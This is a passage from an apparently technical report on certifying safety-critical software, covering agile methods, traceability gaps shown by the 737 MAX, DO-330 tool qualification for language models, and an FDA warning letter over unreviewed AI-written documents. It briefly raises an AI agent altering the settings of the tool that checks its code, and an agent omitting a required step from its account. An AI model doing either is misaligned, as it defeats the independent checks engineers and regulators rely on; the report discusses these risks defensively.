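The adaptations use different terms but follow a similar pattern. Teams settle the main architecture and analyse the hazards early. They complete the requirements for each increment before writing its code, freeze a baseline for each release, and reverify whatever a later change affects.

The evidence for early architecture work is mostly advice. Six papers in the study by Kasauli and colleagues recommend some essential up-front planning, including architecture and hazard analysis, and AAMI gives similar advice on architecture. But Kasauli and colleagues also found that teams struggle to judge how much up-front planning is enough, and that few researchers had examined the trade-off. Umer's company only partly faced this question because it was extending a flight control system it had already certified.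 None of its five requirement changes was critical to the architecture, which may be due more to the system's maturity than to Scrum.

Completing requirements one increment at a time lets a team postpone whatever it doesn't yet understand, as Umer's product owners did with ambiguous stories. But the stories nobody understands may be the ones that would change the design. For the overspeed warning, a team might wait until the fourth sprint to consider what happens if the sensor drops out, then discover that the answer requires a second sensor. Briefly checking during the first sprint whether each deferred story could affect the architecture or the hazards would catch some of these cases.

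Baselines limit how often the team has to run formal checks. A company can baseline every sprint, as Umer's did, and have evidence ready whenever the authority asks. It can also work informally for several sprints and baseline once, which avoids repeating the checks but means the team finds problems later. The choice probably depends on how much of the checking the company has automated.

### The case against agile, and the replies

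Sceptics argue that agile methods solve problems aerospace projects don't have and ignore some of the problems they do have. They say that requirements are well understood at the start, customers aren't available for frequent discussions, the software depends on hardware that nobody can rebuild every four weeks, and certification costs too much to repeat for each increment.

The projects cast doubt on the claim about requirements. Umer's waterfall team accepted no requirement changes after its baseline, but the requirements may still have been wrong, because the company discouraged late changes to avoid the cost of re-verification and usually deferred them to a later release. The team also spent considerable time on rework during final acceptance testing. When the Scrum team tested Altitude Hold in simulated turbulence and saw the aircraft's nose pitching up and down too much, it changed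 the permitted altitude error from 100 feet to 50 within the same sprint. The systems engineers who had to judge that change were already on the team.

Customer contact is possible, but in the survey, 35% of the team said that working as product owners took pilots and systems engineers away from their main jobs. A company that can't get a pilot's time would have to rely on a substitute and would lose some of the early feedback that justified short iterations.

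The hardware objection is stronger. Programmers at Umer's company could check their work within a sprint because a sub-team built simulators and they could also test on the actual flight control computer, which already existed. If engineers are still designing the hardware, its interfaces may change while programmers are writing the software, and a late circuit board can delay every story that needs it. Umer says the findings may not apply to such projects. Simulation can let the software team make progress until the real hardware arrives, but the team will then have to repeat the most important tests on it.

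Agile teams usually handle certification by preparing evidence in every sprint and asking for approval only once. Umer's company did so, partly because putting software into service requires flight tests, which are slow and expensive. Pilots therefore had to wait for the final release to use any of the new modes. Nearly half of the team wanted to go further and run certification as a separate process so that it wouldn't slow the sprints. That might speed up programming, but it would also bring back the buildup of unfinished evidence at the end of the project, which the company had adopted Scrum to avoid.

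## What a complete trace does not show

Certification evidence mostly compares software with its written requirements, whether a company assembles it every sprint or all at the end. If the crew needs the overspeed warning within 300 ms but the requirement allows 500 ms, complete trace links and passing tests won't reveal the problem.

Reviewers examine the requirements, and safety assessors see the derived ones, but they have to spot a bad requirement themselves because a trace link to it looks the same as a link to a good one.

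### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) identifies the automated flight control system as an area of interest in both accidents.

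Attention centred on MCAS, the maneuvering characteristics augmentation system, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, the angle of attack, is too steep. A sensor measures this angle. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had wrongly indicated to MCAS that the aircraft were stalling.

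The FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft lists the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and MCAS's repeated commands after a reset as safety issues.

Both issues could have arisen without a coding error. Suppose a requirement reads "When the measured angle of attack exceeds the limit, command nose down", and the design supplies one sensor. A tester feeds in a high reading, the command appears, and the test passes. The tester has no reason to ask whether the reading is true. The repeated commands could have come from a programming slip, but designers normally specify what happens after a reset, and a test based on that specification would confirm the repetition. This doesn't prove that the MCAS code met all its requirements, but it does show that correct code would not have been enough to prevent these issues.

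The repeated commands also make the crew part of the safety argument. If a pilot counters one command and MCAS issues another, the outcome depends on how quickly the pilot works out what is happening, possibly while other alarms are sounding. Somebody has to assume how quickly pilots will do this and check the assumption with real crews, because a test that feeds signals to the software can't check it.

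The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, examined how the FAA had approved MCAS. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents, according to Reuters. The panel also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). It cited "undue pressures" on some of the Boeing staff who carried out certification work. The panel's members didn't have to agree on its findings, so some may be a minority's view, according to Engineering News' *Regulators' 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*.

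The finding about integration matters most for traceability. DO-178C's trace links start from the system requirements allocated to the software. If the sensor, the software and the crew's response are described in separate documents, each document can be complete and correct on its own, and nobody has to examine what the three do together when the sensor fails.

### A change of battery

A much simpler device failed in a similar way in Afghanistan. A US soldier used a handheld GPS receiver to set the coordinates for an air strike, then saw the low-battery light. He changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The designers had made the receiver load its own position whenever it restarted, so the target was now the soldier's location. Three soldiers reportedly died.

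*Software for Dependable Systems* (US National Research Council, 2007), which discusses the case, suggests that the designers failed to consider the larger system when they defined the safety properties. It argues that a hazard analysis should have revealed the danger, and that the software could then have checked that the target was a safe distance away.

"After a restart, load the current position" is a sensible requirement for a navigation aid. A programmer could implement it correctly, link it to the code and write a test that always passes. The requirement becomes lethal only when the same coordinates can direct a bomb. The danger was probably less obvious than it looks in hindsight, but the missing rule is short, and a team could have written it before design began.

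### Correctness and safety

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, writes in his slides *Aircraft Software Certification* that "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety." DO-178C keeps the same basic approach.

His reasoning follows the order in which engineers work. They ask how each function of the aircraft could fail and how bad the result would be, then change the design to reduce the risk. They repeat this for each system and subsystem until they reach components whose insides they no longer analyse for safety. For those components, they write requirements that the supplier must meet. They treat software as one of these components, so the safety analysis stops at the requirements given to the software team.

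Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that regulators express safety as a rate. A catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion (10⁹) flight hours. He gives one derivation of that figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, it has 100 such conditions. If none of them is to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours.

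DO-178B's objectives concern correctness, and level A has more of them than the lower levels. It isn't obvious why extra reviews and tests would make failures rarer.

Rushby's answer uses an idea from earlier researchers, the chance that software is "perfect", meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is judged against what the requirements should have been, whereas correctness is judged against what somebody wrote. The chance of failure then has an upper limit:

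chance of failure ≤ (chance the software is imperfect) × (chance it fails if imperfect)

More evidence of correctness can reduce the chance that software is imperfect, and extensive operation or testing can reduce the chance that imperfect software fails. If level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and any imperfect software is assumed to fail, then the process must leave only about a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection. Rushby doubts that the process achieves this. Judging from several incidents, he estimates that recent software fails perhaps once in 10 million hours, or more often. He thinks whole-aircraft testing could plausibly bring the chance that imperfect software fails below one in a thousand, which leaves a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000. He admits to taking shortcuts, including mixing rates per hour with chances per use, so the result is only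 a rough indication.

The formula also implies a limit on what tracing can achieve. If the requirements have a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a dangerous mistake, the chance of imperfection is at least one in a thousand, even if the code matches them exactly. More tests against the same requirements lower that figure only if somebody spots the mistake while testing.

Rushby goes further and claims that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He places the weakness between the system requirements and the high-level software requirements, even though the two must be linked. One of his examples is an Airbus A340 that lost power in one engine in 2005 and diverted to Amsterdam. A fuel-management computer had failed but stayed in control, although a working backup was available.

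The claim that coding errors rarely cause incidents rests on incident reports and anecdotes, because companies don't publish their internal data. It also depends on how people classify the failures. Rushby counts the A340's fault as a requirements error, while the National Research Council describes it as "faulty logic in the software". Still, if the claim is true, it suggests that DO-178B's checks are good at catching coding errors, which is also Rushby's view. He thinks the remaining effort should go into analysing requirements and into simple monitors that check a safety rule while the system runs. The distance check on the GPS receiver would have been such a monitor.

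### How much evidence supports the rules

These standards would be easier to judge if somebody had measured what each rule contributes. The 2007 study found that evidence for the effectiveness of certification schemes is "hard to come by". Its summary, published by the National Academies, describes a "pervasive lack of evidence" that extends to development methods and the benefits of certification. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby writes that the standards-based approach has "No causal or evidential link from processes to goals".

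The National Research Council accepts that avionics software has a good record but says this doesn't show that any particular step in DO-178B is necessary or worth its cost. Its main example is a 2001 paper by German and Mooney, who compared software certified to levels A and B. They found no discernible difference in the number of remaining anomalies, which included many serious, safety-related defects. Since the main difference between the levels is MC/DC, the study concludes that MC/DC, at least as practised on that software, did little to expose serious defects. In a survey the study cites, 59% of respondents said it rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did.

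This is one comparison, and level A software may be harder to write, in which case equal numbers of anomalies could hide a real benefit. Rushby also thinks MC/DC helps in less obvious ways. Because the tests must come from the requirements and still reach every branch, companies have to write detailed requirements, and they find code that no test can reach. Testers who were asked how many bugs MC/DC found wouldn't have counted either effect. But if the effects were large, level A software should have had fewer defects, and in this comparison it didn't.

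Defenders of the standard point to its service record. AdaCore, which sells verification tools, argues in *Certification QA* that very few commercial aircraft incidents have been linked to software, and that the usual causes are human error or a system-level defect, such as an incomplete safety analysis. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, which predates DO-178C, makes the same case, stating that "no accident has been solely attributed to software". As of about 2012, Rushby knew of no crash in passenger service that investigators had blamed on a software error.

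DO-178B probably contributed to the impressive safety record, but Rushby lists other possible causes: thorough accident investigations, experienced companies with a safety culture, close supervision of suppliers, and designs that change slowly. If those causes account for much of the record, a newcomer that copied only the paperwork would get less protection than the record suggests.

The defence also depends on attributing system-level defects to something other than software. An unsafe requirement is a system-level defect, so on this view the 737 MAX crashes need not count against the standard. That is fair to DO-178C, which was never meant to replace the aircraft's safety assessment. But accepting this argument means accepting Rushby's point, and a clean software record does not protect passengers from unsafe requirements.

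The National Research Council proposes that developers state their claims about a system explicitly and assemble the evidence into a "dependability case" that outsiders can evaluate. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. Developers would at least have to write down why one sensor is enough. But having a case does not guarantee safety. Rushby notes that an inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

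### Links added late and links left behind

A complete trace may also be inaccurate, because teams may add links long after writing the code or fail to update them when the code changes.

Adding links late can hide the problem that tracing should expose. A team that links its code as it goes will notice that the unrequested line discarding speed readings above 1,000 knots has no requirement to link to. But an engineer who fills in the matrix a year later, with an audit approaching, is likely to link the line to the nearest requirement, "read the speed every 50 ms". The records then no longer show an orphan, so the safety engineers never hear about it.

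The National Research Council found that vendors seeking certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of software products, typically hired a contractor to study the product after it was finished and write the required documents and tests. Other contractors then reviewed them. Evaluators could approve a product without deeply understanding how it worked.

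Microsoft's evaluation of Windows 2000 under this scheme cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the release. Windows Server 2003, developed with threat modelling and automated code analysis, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before anyone had evaluated it. This comparison comes from a committee member who took part in the work at Microsoft. Late paperwork isn't the only explanation for the difference, because the scheme examined security features rather than coding errors. Still, the comparison shows how little one can learn about a product from a finished set of documents.

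Links that start out accurate can also become outdated. Most companies keep the links in a separate tool, and as Schlathölter points out, a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement without the tool flagging it. Or if somebody changes the overspeed filter from three readings to two, the link still points to the right function, but the reviewed explanation, including its sum of the delays, still describes the old version. DO-178C's change procedures should catch this if the programmer follows them and looks beyond the code.

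Updating links by hand is tedious. In a study of 55 practitioners cited by Schlathölter, 80% named cost as the main barrier to traceability, and rapid iterations frequently broke manual links. He also cites evidence from Mäder and Egyed that developers with current links do maintenance faster and make fewer mistakes. Maintenance mistakes can lead to device recalls. The FDA attributed 242 of the 3,140 recalls it examined from 1992 to 1998 to faulty software. According to the National Research Council, almost 80% of those 242 came from defects introduced during maintenance, though nobody knows how many involved outdated records.

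Schlathölter's remedy is to generate a small piece of code for each requirement and have programmers refer to it wherever they implement or test the requirement. If somebody withdraws the requirement, the build first produces warnings and later fails. He illustrates the approach with a generic example but reports no trial. The approach would reliably catch a reference to a deleted requirement, but it couldn't check whether the code beside a valid reference meets the requirement, so the two-reading filter would still compile.

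### What EASA and the FAA treat as essential

Even if nobody has measured which rules matter, regulators have to decide which ones an alternative to DO-178C must keep. EASA and the FAA set up a task force with industry in June 2019 to work this out. It delivered a first set of criteria in June 2021 and tried them on the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262. The revised version, EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer"* (2023), came out that October. The "abstraction layer" is a list of 20 criteria for software and airborne electronic hardware (SW&AEH). The group derived them by asking what each activity in DO-178C and its hardware counterpart achieves, and why it is needed.

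The whole list presupposes written requirements. These are the criteria closest to tracing, with the software levels to which they apply:

| What the process must ensure | Levels |
|---|---|
| A complete, correct and recorded understanding of what the software is expected to do | A to D |
| Agreement with system engineers and safety assessors on any function that emerges during development | A to D |
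| Two-way links between system requirements and software requirements | A to D |
| Two-way links between requirements and source code | A to C |
| Two-way links between requirements and the evidence that checks them | A to D |
| A defined way to find code that the requirements-based tests missed | A to C |
| A route for sending wrong or inadequate inputs back to whoever can correct them | A to D |
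| Control over changes | A to D |

At levels A and B, the checks must also be independent, though the independent checker can be a tool instead of a person.

The criteria are less prescriptive than DO-178C. They call for a suitable measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code but don't require MC/DC. They allow one level of requirements instead of two if programmers can write code directly from it. Like DO-178C, they let requirements change during the work, which is partly why they treat sending corrections back as essential.

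The 20 criteria don't close the gap Rushby describes. They apply to a software or hardware item, or a closely connected group of items, and start from the system requirements. A process could satisfy all 20 while faithfully implementing a function that relies on one sensor. The task force also excludes artificial intelligence and machine learning, which it expects to need new "learning assurance" concepts.

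No company can use the list to get a product approved today. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) says the list is for standards bodies, industry associations and recognised working groups, and doesn't envisage authorities using it to certify a particular product. Duvivier's *Webinar Task Force SW&AEH "Abstraction Layer"* (2024), a set of EASA and FAA slides, says the trial on ISO 26262 was incomplete. It also says that probably no alternative standard will meet every criterion, so users would have to do extra work to fill the gaps. For now, the list is most useful as the regulators' account of what the rules are for.

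### When to settle the requirements

Teams can find a wrong requirement by trying the software, which is the best argument for short iterations in this kind of work. Umer's team tightened its altitude limit after a simulated flight, and the pump's tester found the mute problem by acting as a nurse might.

Repeating the same demonstration doesn't help, however. A team could demonstrate the GPS receiver every two weeks for a year, set a target, press "Fire" and see the right coordinates each time. The fault would appear only if somebody changed the battery halfway through a demonstration. The definition of done for each increment should therefore include, alongside the trace links, a session in which people try to make it fail by disabling sensors, cutting the power and using it in the wrong order.

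Some requirements shouldn't wait for a demonstration. "The receiver must never send its own position as a target" doesn't depend on the screen layout or the choice of battery, and discovering it by experiment would be reckless. A team can write rules like this at the start, from the hazard analysis, and leave details such as the length of a mute or the number of filter readings until it has something to try. A mistake in the details will usually require only a change request and some retesting.

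Who attends the session also matters. Suppose a simulated flight shows that one faulty sensor can push the plane's nose down. The software team can add a filter, but it can't add a second sensor or decide how much to expect of the pilots. Unless systems and safety engineers attend, the team will probably write a well-tested patch and leave the unsafe requirement in place.

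## Checking the output or qualifying the tool

A company that uses a tool to do part of its development work is still responsible for the result. Under DO-178C, its engineers can check the tool's output, or the company can qualify the tool, which means showing in advance that engineers can rely on it without checking its output each time.

### When a tool needs qualifying

The test comes from DO-330, the companion document on software tools, which Lawford quotes in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, a set of slides he calls preliminary. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process "without its output verified as specified in section 6". An editor that colours code does nothing the standard requires, so it doesn't need qualification. A tool that does required work doesn't need it either, as long as the team verifies everything the tool produces.

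Section 6 of DO-178C describes verification as usually a combination of reviews, analyses and tests, and warns that testing in general cannot show that errors are absent. So an engineer who runs the overspeed code once and hears the tone has not verified it.

Under this rule, avionics companies don't normally qualify their compilers, even though a compiler error could end up in the aircraft, because they test the compiled program. Nobody repeats a coverage tool's count by hand, though, so a company that relies on the tool's report has to qualify it.

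DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, requires confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes the tool replaces, so a tool can qualify without being perfect.

### What sets the qualification level

There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software level and on what an error in the tool could do. Lawford's slides give the levels as follows, and EASA publishes matching ones for tools that companies qualified under the older rules:

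| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: it does a check, and the company uses the result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: it does a check and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose the overspeed team draws its warning logic as a diagram and uses a code generator to turn it into code. If the generator writes OR where the diagram has AND, and nobody catches the mistake, it goes into the aircraft. For level A software, the generator must therefore be qualified to TQL-1 unless engineers verify the code.

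Suppose the team uses a test checker that compares recorded results with expected ones and lists any mismatches. A faulty checker can't add an error to the software, but it can miss one that is already there, so the tool needs TQL-5.

Criterion 2 covers the cases in between. Lawford's example is a team that uses a tool to prove that the code meets its low-level requirements, then argues that it no longer needs unit tests. Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215* (2013) explains that this raises the required tool qualification level for software at levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks to catch errors, and the team wants to use the tool's result to justify removing one. If the team keeps the unit tests, the same tool needs only TQL-5.

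The levels require very different amounts of effort. Lawford, citing Nick Tudor of the verification company D-RisQ, lists 14 objectives for TQL-5 and another 24 for TQL-4. A company can meet the TQL-5 objectives without any data from the tool's developer. At TQL-4, it needs requirements that describe everything the tool does, and evidence that the tool meets them. According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software itself.

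In return, a company with a qualified generator can skip most of the usual checks on the source code. It still has to analyse the program's timing and memory use, and confirm that the generator processed every input file. Pothon summarises what qualification establishes as "What is in the model is in the code", so if the diagram leaves out the lost sensor reading, the code will too.

### What qualifying a language model would take

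When Pothon wrote, code generators were the main, and perhaps only, example of a criterion 1 tool. A language model that writes flight code also meets criterion 1, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. At level A, a company that wanted to use the code without checking it would have to qualify the model at TQL-1.

Qualifying the tool would start with the tool operational requirements, which define what the company needs the tool to do, from which inputs and in what environment. For the overspeed software, the model might be required to turn low-level requirements in a fixed format into C functions that follow the company's coding standard. An experienced team could write this part.

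The difficulties start with the next step, the tool requirements. These must cover all of the tool's functions, including those the company doesn't use. For a code generator, they also contain the rules for translating each kind of input into code, and qualification consists largely of checking that the rules are right and that the tool follows them. A language model has no such list of rules. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer set by training it on text.

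The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes the same obstacle for neural networks on board aircraft. Engineers can't trace a network's weights to higher-level requirements, which breaks the usual chain from requirement to implementation. The same problem applies to a network that runs on a programmer's computer.

Under DO-330, the tool requirements should also identify failure modes and describe how the tool responds to them, so that it doesn't produce wrong output. A conventional generator can stop with an error message when it meets a diagram it can't translate, whereas a language model may return plausible code for a requirement that makes no sense, with nothing in the output to show that it failed.

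The company would also need the model's developer to cooperate. When a company buys a tool, DO-330 typically assigns the developer all the objectives for building the tool and most of those for verifying it. A buyer can't reconstruct the evidence for those objectives when another company built the model.

Then there is the matter of getting the same answer twice. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool and its uses with language models, observes that certification frameworks assume a verification tool gives the same output for the same input. It separates three kinds of variation in language models:

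- The output can vary from run to run. Engineers can reduce this by fixing the model's random settings, though some variation may remain because of the way the servers process requests.
- The output can vary between versions. Engineers can deal with this by staying on one version.
- The output can vary when somebody rewords the request without changing its meaning. The survey considers this the least tractable of the three.

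Fixing a model's version and settings makes it more repeatable, but it can still make the same mistake every time. Its sensitivity to wording matters more for qualification. If a template-based generator handles a representative set of diagrams correctly, engineers can reasonably expect it to handle similar ones correctly, because the same rules apply. A language model that turns 500 requirements into correct code may still get the 501st wrong because of its wording.

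A model used only as a checker looks easier to qualify. A model that reviews code against the coding standard could miss an error but not insert one, so it would need only TQL-5, and the company could qualify it without the model's developer. The company would still have to state which errors the model finds and show that it finds them. Human reviewers also miss errors, which helps the company's case, but the company would need figures for both. The authority would also have to accept a measured rate of missed errors in place of a tool that behaves predictably. An early proposal of this kind would be risky for any project with a delivery date.

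### What happens when the tool changes

A company qualifies a tool for use on a particular system, in a particular version and environment. DO-330 sets out what happens in three cases when the company wants to go on using it. The middle column follows Pothon, and the last applies each case to a language model:

| Case | What the company must do | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Confirm that the version, data, operational requirements and environment are the same, and that the new use needs the same qualification level or a lower one | A model stored on the company's own computers, with the same weights, settings and standing instructions |
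| Only the environment has changed | Show that the earlier evidence represents the new environment, and review the user's own tests of the tool | The same model on new servers |
| The tool has changed | Analyse the impact and repeat whatever verification the analysis identifies | A new version of the model |

Zietsman points out that the default is invalidation, so the company has to assume that the qualification has lapsed unless it can show that its evidence still holds.

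A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, fits this scheme badly. The provider can change the weights, hidden instructions or serving software, sometimes without notice, so the company may not know which case it is in. Even if the provider announces a new version, the company can't do a useful impact analysis. An engineer can compare the old and new source code of an ordinary tool and see, for example, that only the report layout changed. Retraining a model may change most of its weights, and comparing them doesn't show which answers will differ, so the only safe course is to repeat all the tests.

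Some providers let customers stay on a named model version, but only while the provider keeps it running, and aircraft software can stay in service for decades. A company can avoid this problem by holding the model's weights itself. This is the only arrangement in which the "nothing has changed" case is realistic, but it doesn't supply the missing translation rules.

### Checking the output

So checking the output is the only practical route today for code written by a language model. It also removes most of the difficulties with changing models. Once engineers have reviewed, tested and baselined the overspeed filter, a new model version doesn't invalidate it. Nor does it matter that the model would write the filter differently tomorrow, because nobody will generate it again.

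The team should still record which model it used. EASA says a change impact analysis should cover, where applicable, a new tool version or a change in how the team uses a tool.

A team that checks the model's output instead of qualifying the model still has to do all the checking it would do for a human programmer's code. Somebody has to compare the filter with its low-level requirements, the architecture and the coding standard, and confirm the trace links. The team runs the tests and coverage analysis as usual, and at level A someone other than the author has to do many of the checks. If the model also writes the test procedures, somebody has to review those too, or the company has to qualify the model at TQL-5 for that job.

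The Altitude Hold story in Umer's study has 22 tasks, five of them coding. If a model did those five instantly, the other 17 would remain. It could draft some of those, such as the simulation software and the trace updates, but each draft would need checking. Tasks vary in length, so these counts don't convert to hours, but a model that writes code ten times faster won't let a team finish in a tenth of the time.

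*Streamlined Airborne Software Development for Large UAVs* (2025) describes a template-based generator for the code that passes messages between systems on large drones. The generator's developers found that checking its output by hand was laborious and error-prone. A reviewer soon learns what to expect from fixed templates, but a language model may solve the same problem differently each time, so its code is probably harder to review.

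### Letting qualified tools do part of the checking

The drone developers want to automate their checks. One planned tool would map each section of generated code to the part of the interface definition it implements. Another would compare the messages the code produces with those the definition specifies. If these tools work, they plan to seek TQL-5 qualification so that aircraft can use the generated code up to level C.

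That level makes sense only for the checking tools, because a generator whose output went into level C software unchecked would need TQL-3. The choice of level C may be deliberate, since at levels A and B a checking tool needs TQL-4 if the company uses its results to skip other work.

A team could do the same with a language model, leaving the model unqualified and qualifying the tools that check its code. Pothon reports that DO-330's supporting material discusses this arrangement and raises several points:

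- The qualified tool has to cover all the verification objectives that apply to the output, or people have to cover the rest. A tool that checks coding rules can't tell whether the overspeed filter waits for the right number of readings.
- The team has to run the qualified tool in the configuration it was qualified for.
- The two tools shouldn't share a cause of error, such as a common software library.
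- The unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the qualified one. An AI agent that can edit files could alter the checker's settings, so the team would need to keep these out of its reach.

Two recent research systems use this division of labour. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) presents FORGE, in which a language model drafts code in a restricted form of Java and verification tools accept or reject it. One of these tools, FDR4, checks mathematically whether a detailed design behaves as a more abstract one allows. The paper describes the results as evidence, "not a certification". A company would still need, among other things, tool qualification, validated requirements and independent checks.

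*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes the other system, a coding assistant that checks code against automotive rules. Most coding agents decide when to run their checks, but this one also lets developers run them at any time on any code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The checks cover architecture and coding patterns, so a developer still has to compare the code with its requirement.

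The checking tools can be hard to qualify too, especially the ones that rely on mathematical proof. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, studied whether a company could leave the proof tool unqualified if the tool writes out its reasoning as a certificate and a separate, qualified program checks each certificate. This approach would suit a language model that writes proofs, since it wouldn't matter how the model arrived at a proof that the checker accepts.

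Comparing the answers of two unqualified tools is a more doubtful way to avoid qualification. Lawford finds that, on a literal reading, neither tool would need qualifying if each does the same check and somebody compares the results. Pothon disagrees in most cases, because he regards a second, dissimilar tool as a change to the development process, after which the company must apply the usual criteria to each tool. His reading is safer to plan around, and it is also relevant to companies that hope to compare the answers of two language models.

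Umer warns that the burden of qualifying tools can cancel out the benefits of automation. His company used tools already qualified under DO-330 for static analysis (examining code without running it), coverage, traceability and coding rules. A team that brings in a language model would do well to start with tools like these, so that it can add the model without qualifying anything new.

### What aviation regulators have said

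The FAA doesn't appear to have published any rule or guidance specifically on airborne code written by AI. The closest document is its 2024 roadmap, which acknowledges that existing regulations and guidance did not anticipate the use of AI in the safety lifecycle but considers them general enough to apply. Companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". This fits the output-checking route well, since DO-178C's objectives don't depend on who or what wrote the code.

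The FAA made research into language models for software development, testing and traceability a high priority because people also make errors in these activities and a model might make fewer. It warned that a model may also invent material or fail to meet some criteria. Another of its principles is to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, never as a human, so that responsibility stays with the people who design the system.

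In the same roadmap, the FAA planned a draft policy statement for the end of 2024. It would ask companies to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in developing documents, and to discuss a certification path early. It is unclear whether the FAA issued the statement. Either way, a company should use the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification to disclose its use of AI, as it should with any other unusual working method.

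Two newer American documents don't fill the gap. FAA's *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers use by the agency's own staff. DOT (2026), the US Department of Transportation's AI policy, excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. *BWB and AI*, a mid-2026 blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, says the FAA has no rule or advisory circular for assessing an aircraft design based on AI. EASA's notice on DO-178C dates from 2017 and doesn't mention language models.

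### AI inside the aircraft

All of this concerns AI that helps people write ordinary software. The finished overspeed warning contains no AI, and engineers can trace and test it like any other program. A system that uses a neural network in flight, for example to recognise a runway in a camera image, raises a different problem because the authority has to approve the network itself.

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, formed a joint committee on this in 2019. Its main project is a standard for aeronautical systems that contain machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). The draft went out for comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

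The publication date keeps moving. EUROCAE once gave December 2025 as its target, but its *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due in June 2026, and Zietsman gives December 2026. He also reports that EASA has proposed, for comment, means of compliance and guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. A team that uses a language model only to write conventional code has no reason to wait for either text.

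### Tools in medical device companies

Medical device rules have no equivalent of the five levels. Manufacturers must validate the software they use in production and in their quality systems, which means confirming that it does what they need. In the United States, this duty now comes from ISO 13485. The standard is paywalled, but by the usual account it requires manufacturers to validate such software before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk.

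The FDA's guidance on Computer Software Assurance, finalised in September 2025, covers the software tools a manufacturer uses, not the software in the device. The manufacturer identifies what it uses a tool for, then asks whether a failure could lead to a quality problem that endangers patients. If so, it tests the tool more rigorously. If not, lighter and less formal testing may be enough.

Suppose an AI agent drafts the code for the infusion pump's blocked-line alarm. Programmers review the code and testers try it on a pump, so a mistake by the agent has to get past both. If the company also uses a script to mark each alarm test as passed or failed, and nobody looks at the readings, the script deserves more thorough testing than the agent, even though it is much simpler. This is close to DO-178C's logic, but the manufacturer has more freedom to decide how much evidence is enough.

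### The Purolea letter

A drug company has already been in trouble for relying on AI-written documents without checking them. On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, after a three-day inspection the previous October. According to the letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

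The FDA objected to the company's failure to review the documents for accuracy and compliance, not to the drafting itself. That failure violated the rules on the duties of a drug maker's quality unit. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

Investigators also found that the company had distributed its products without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. The company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

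The plant had many problems besides its use of AI. The inspector saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas. The company released products without testing them for microbes, didn't properly test its ingredients, and sold unapproved drugs labelled for shingles and genital herpes. It would probably have received a warning letter even if it had written every document without AI, so the case doesn't show how the FDA would treat a competent manufacturer that skipped a few reviews. The letter is also based on drug manufacturing rules, which don't apply to medical device software.

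Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), reads it much the same way. She thinks the problem was that nobody at the company knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. She doesn't think the FDA objects to using AI to draft documents.

The missing process validation is the most useful detail for software teams. A reviewer could have read every document the agents produced, found each one accurate, and still not noticed that an activity was absent. The pump's hazard records have the same weakness, because a cause nobody thought of leaves no visible gap. To catch an omission, the reviewer needs a list that didn't come from the agent, such as the regulation, the standard's clauses for the software's safety class, or the objectives for its software level.

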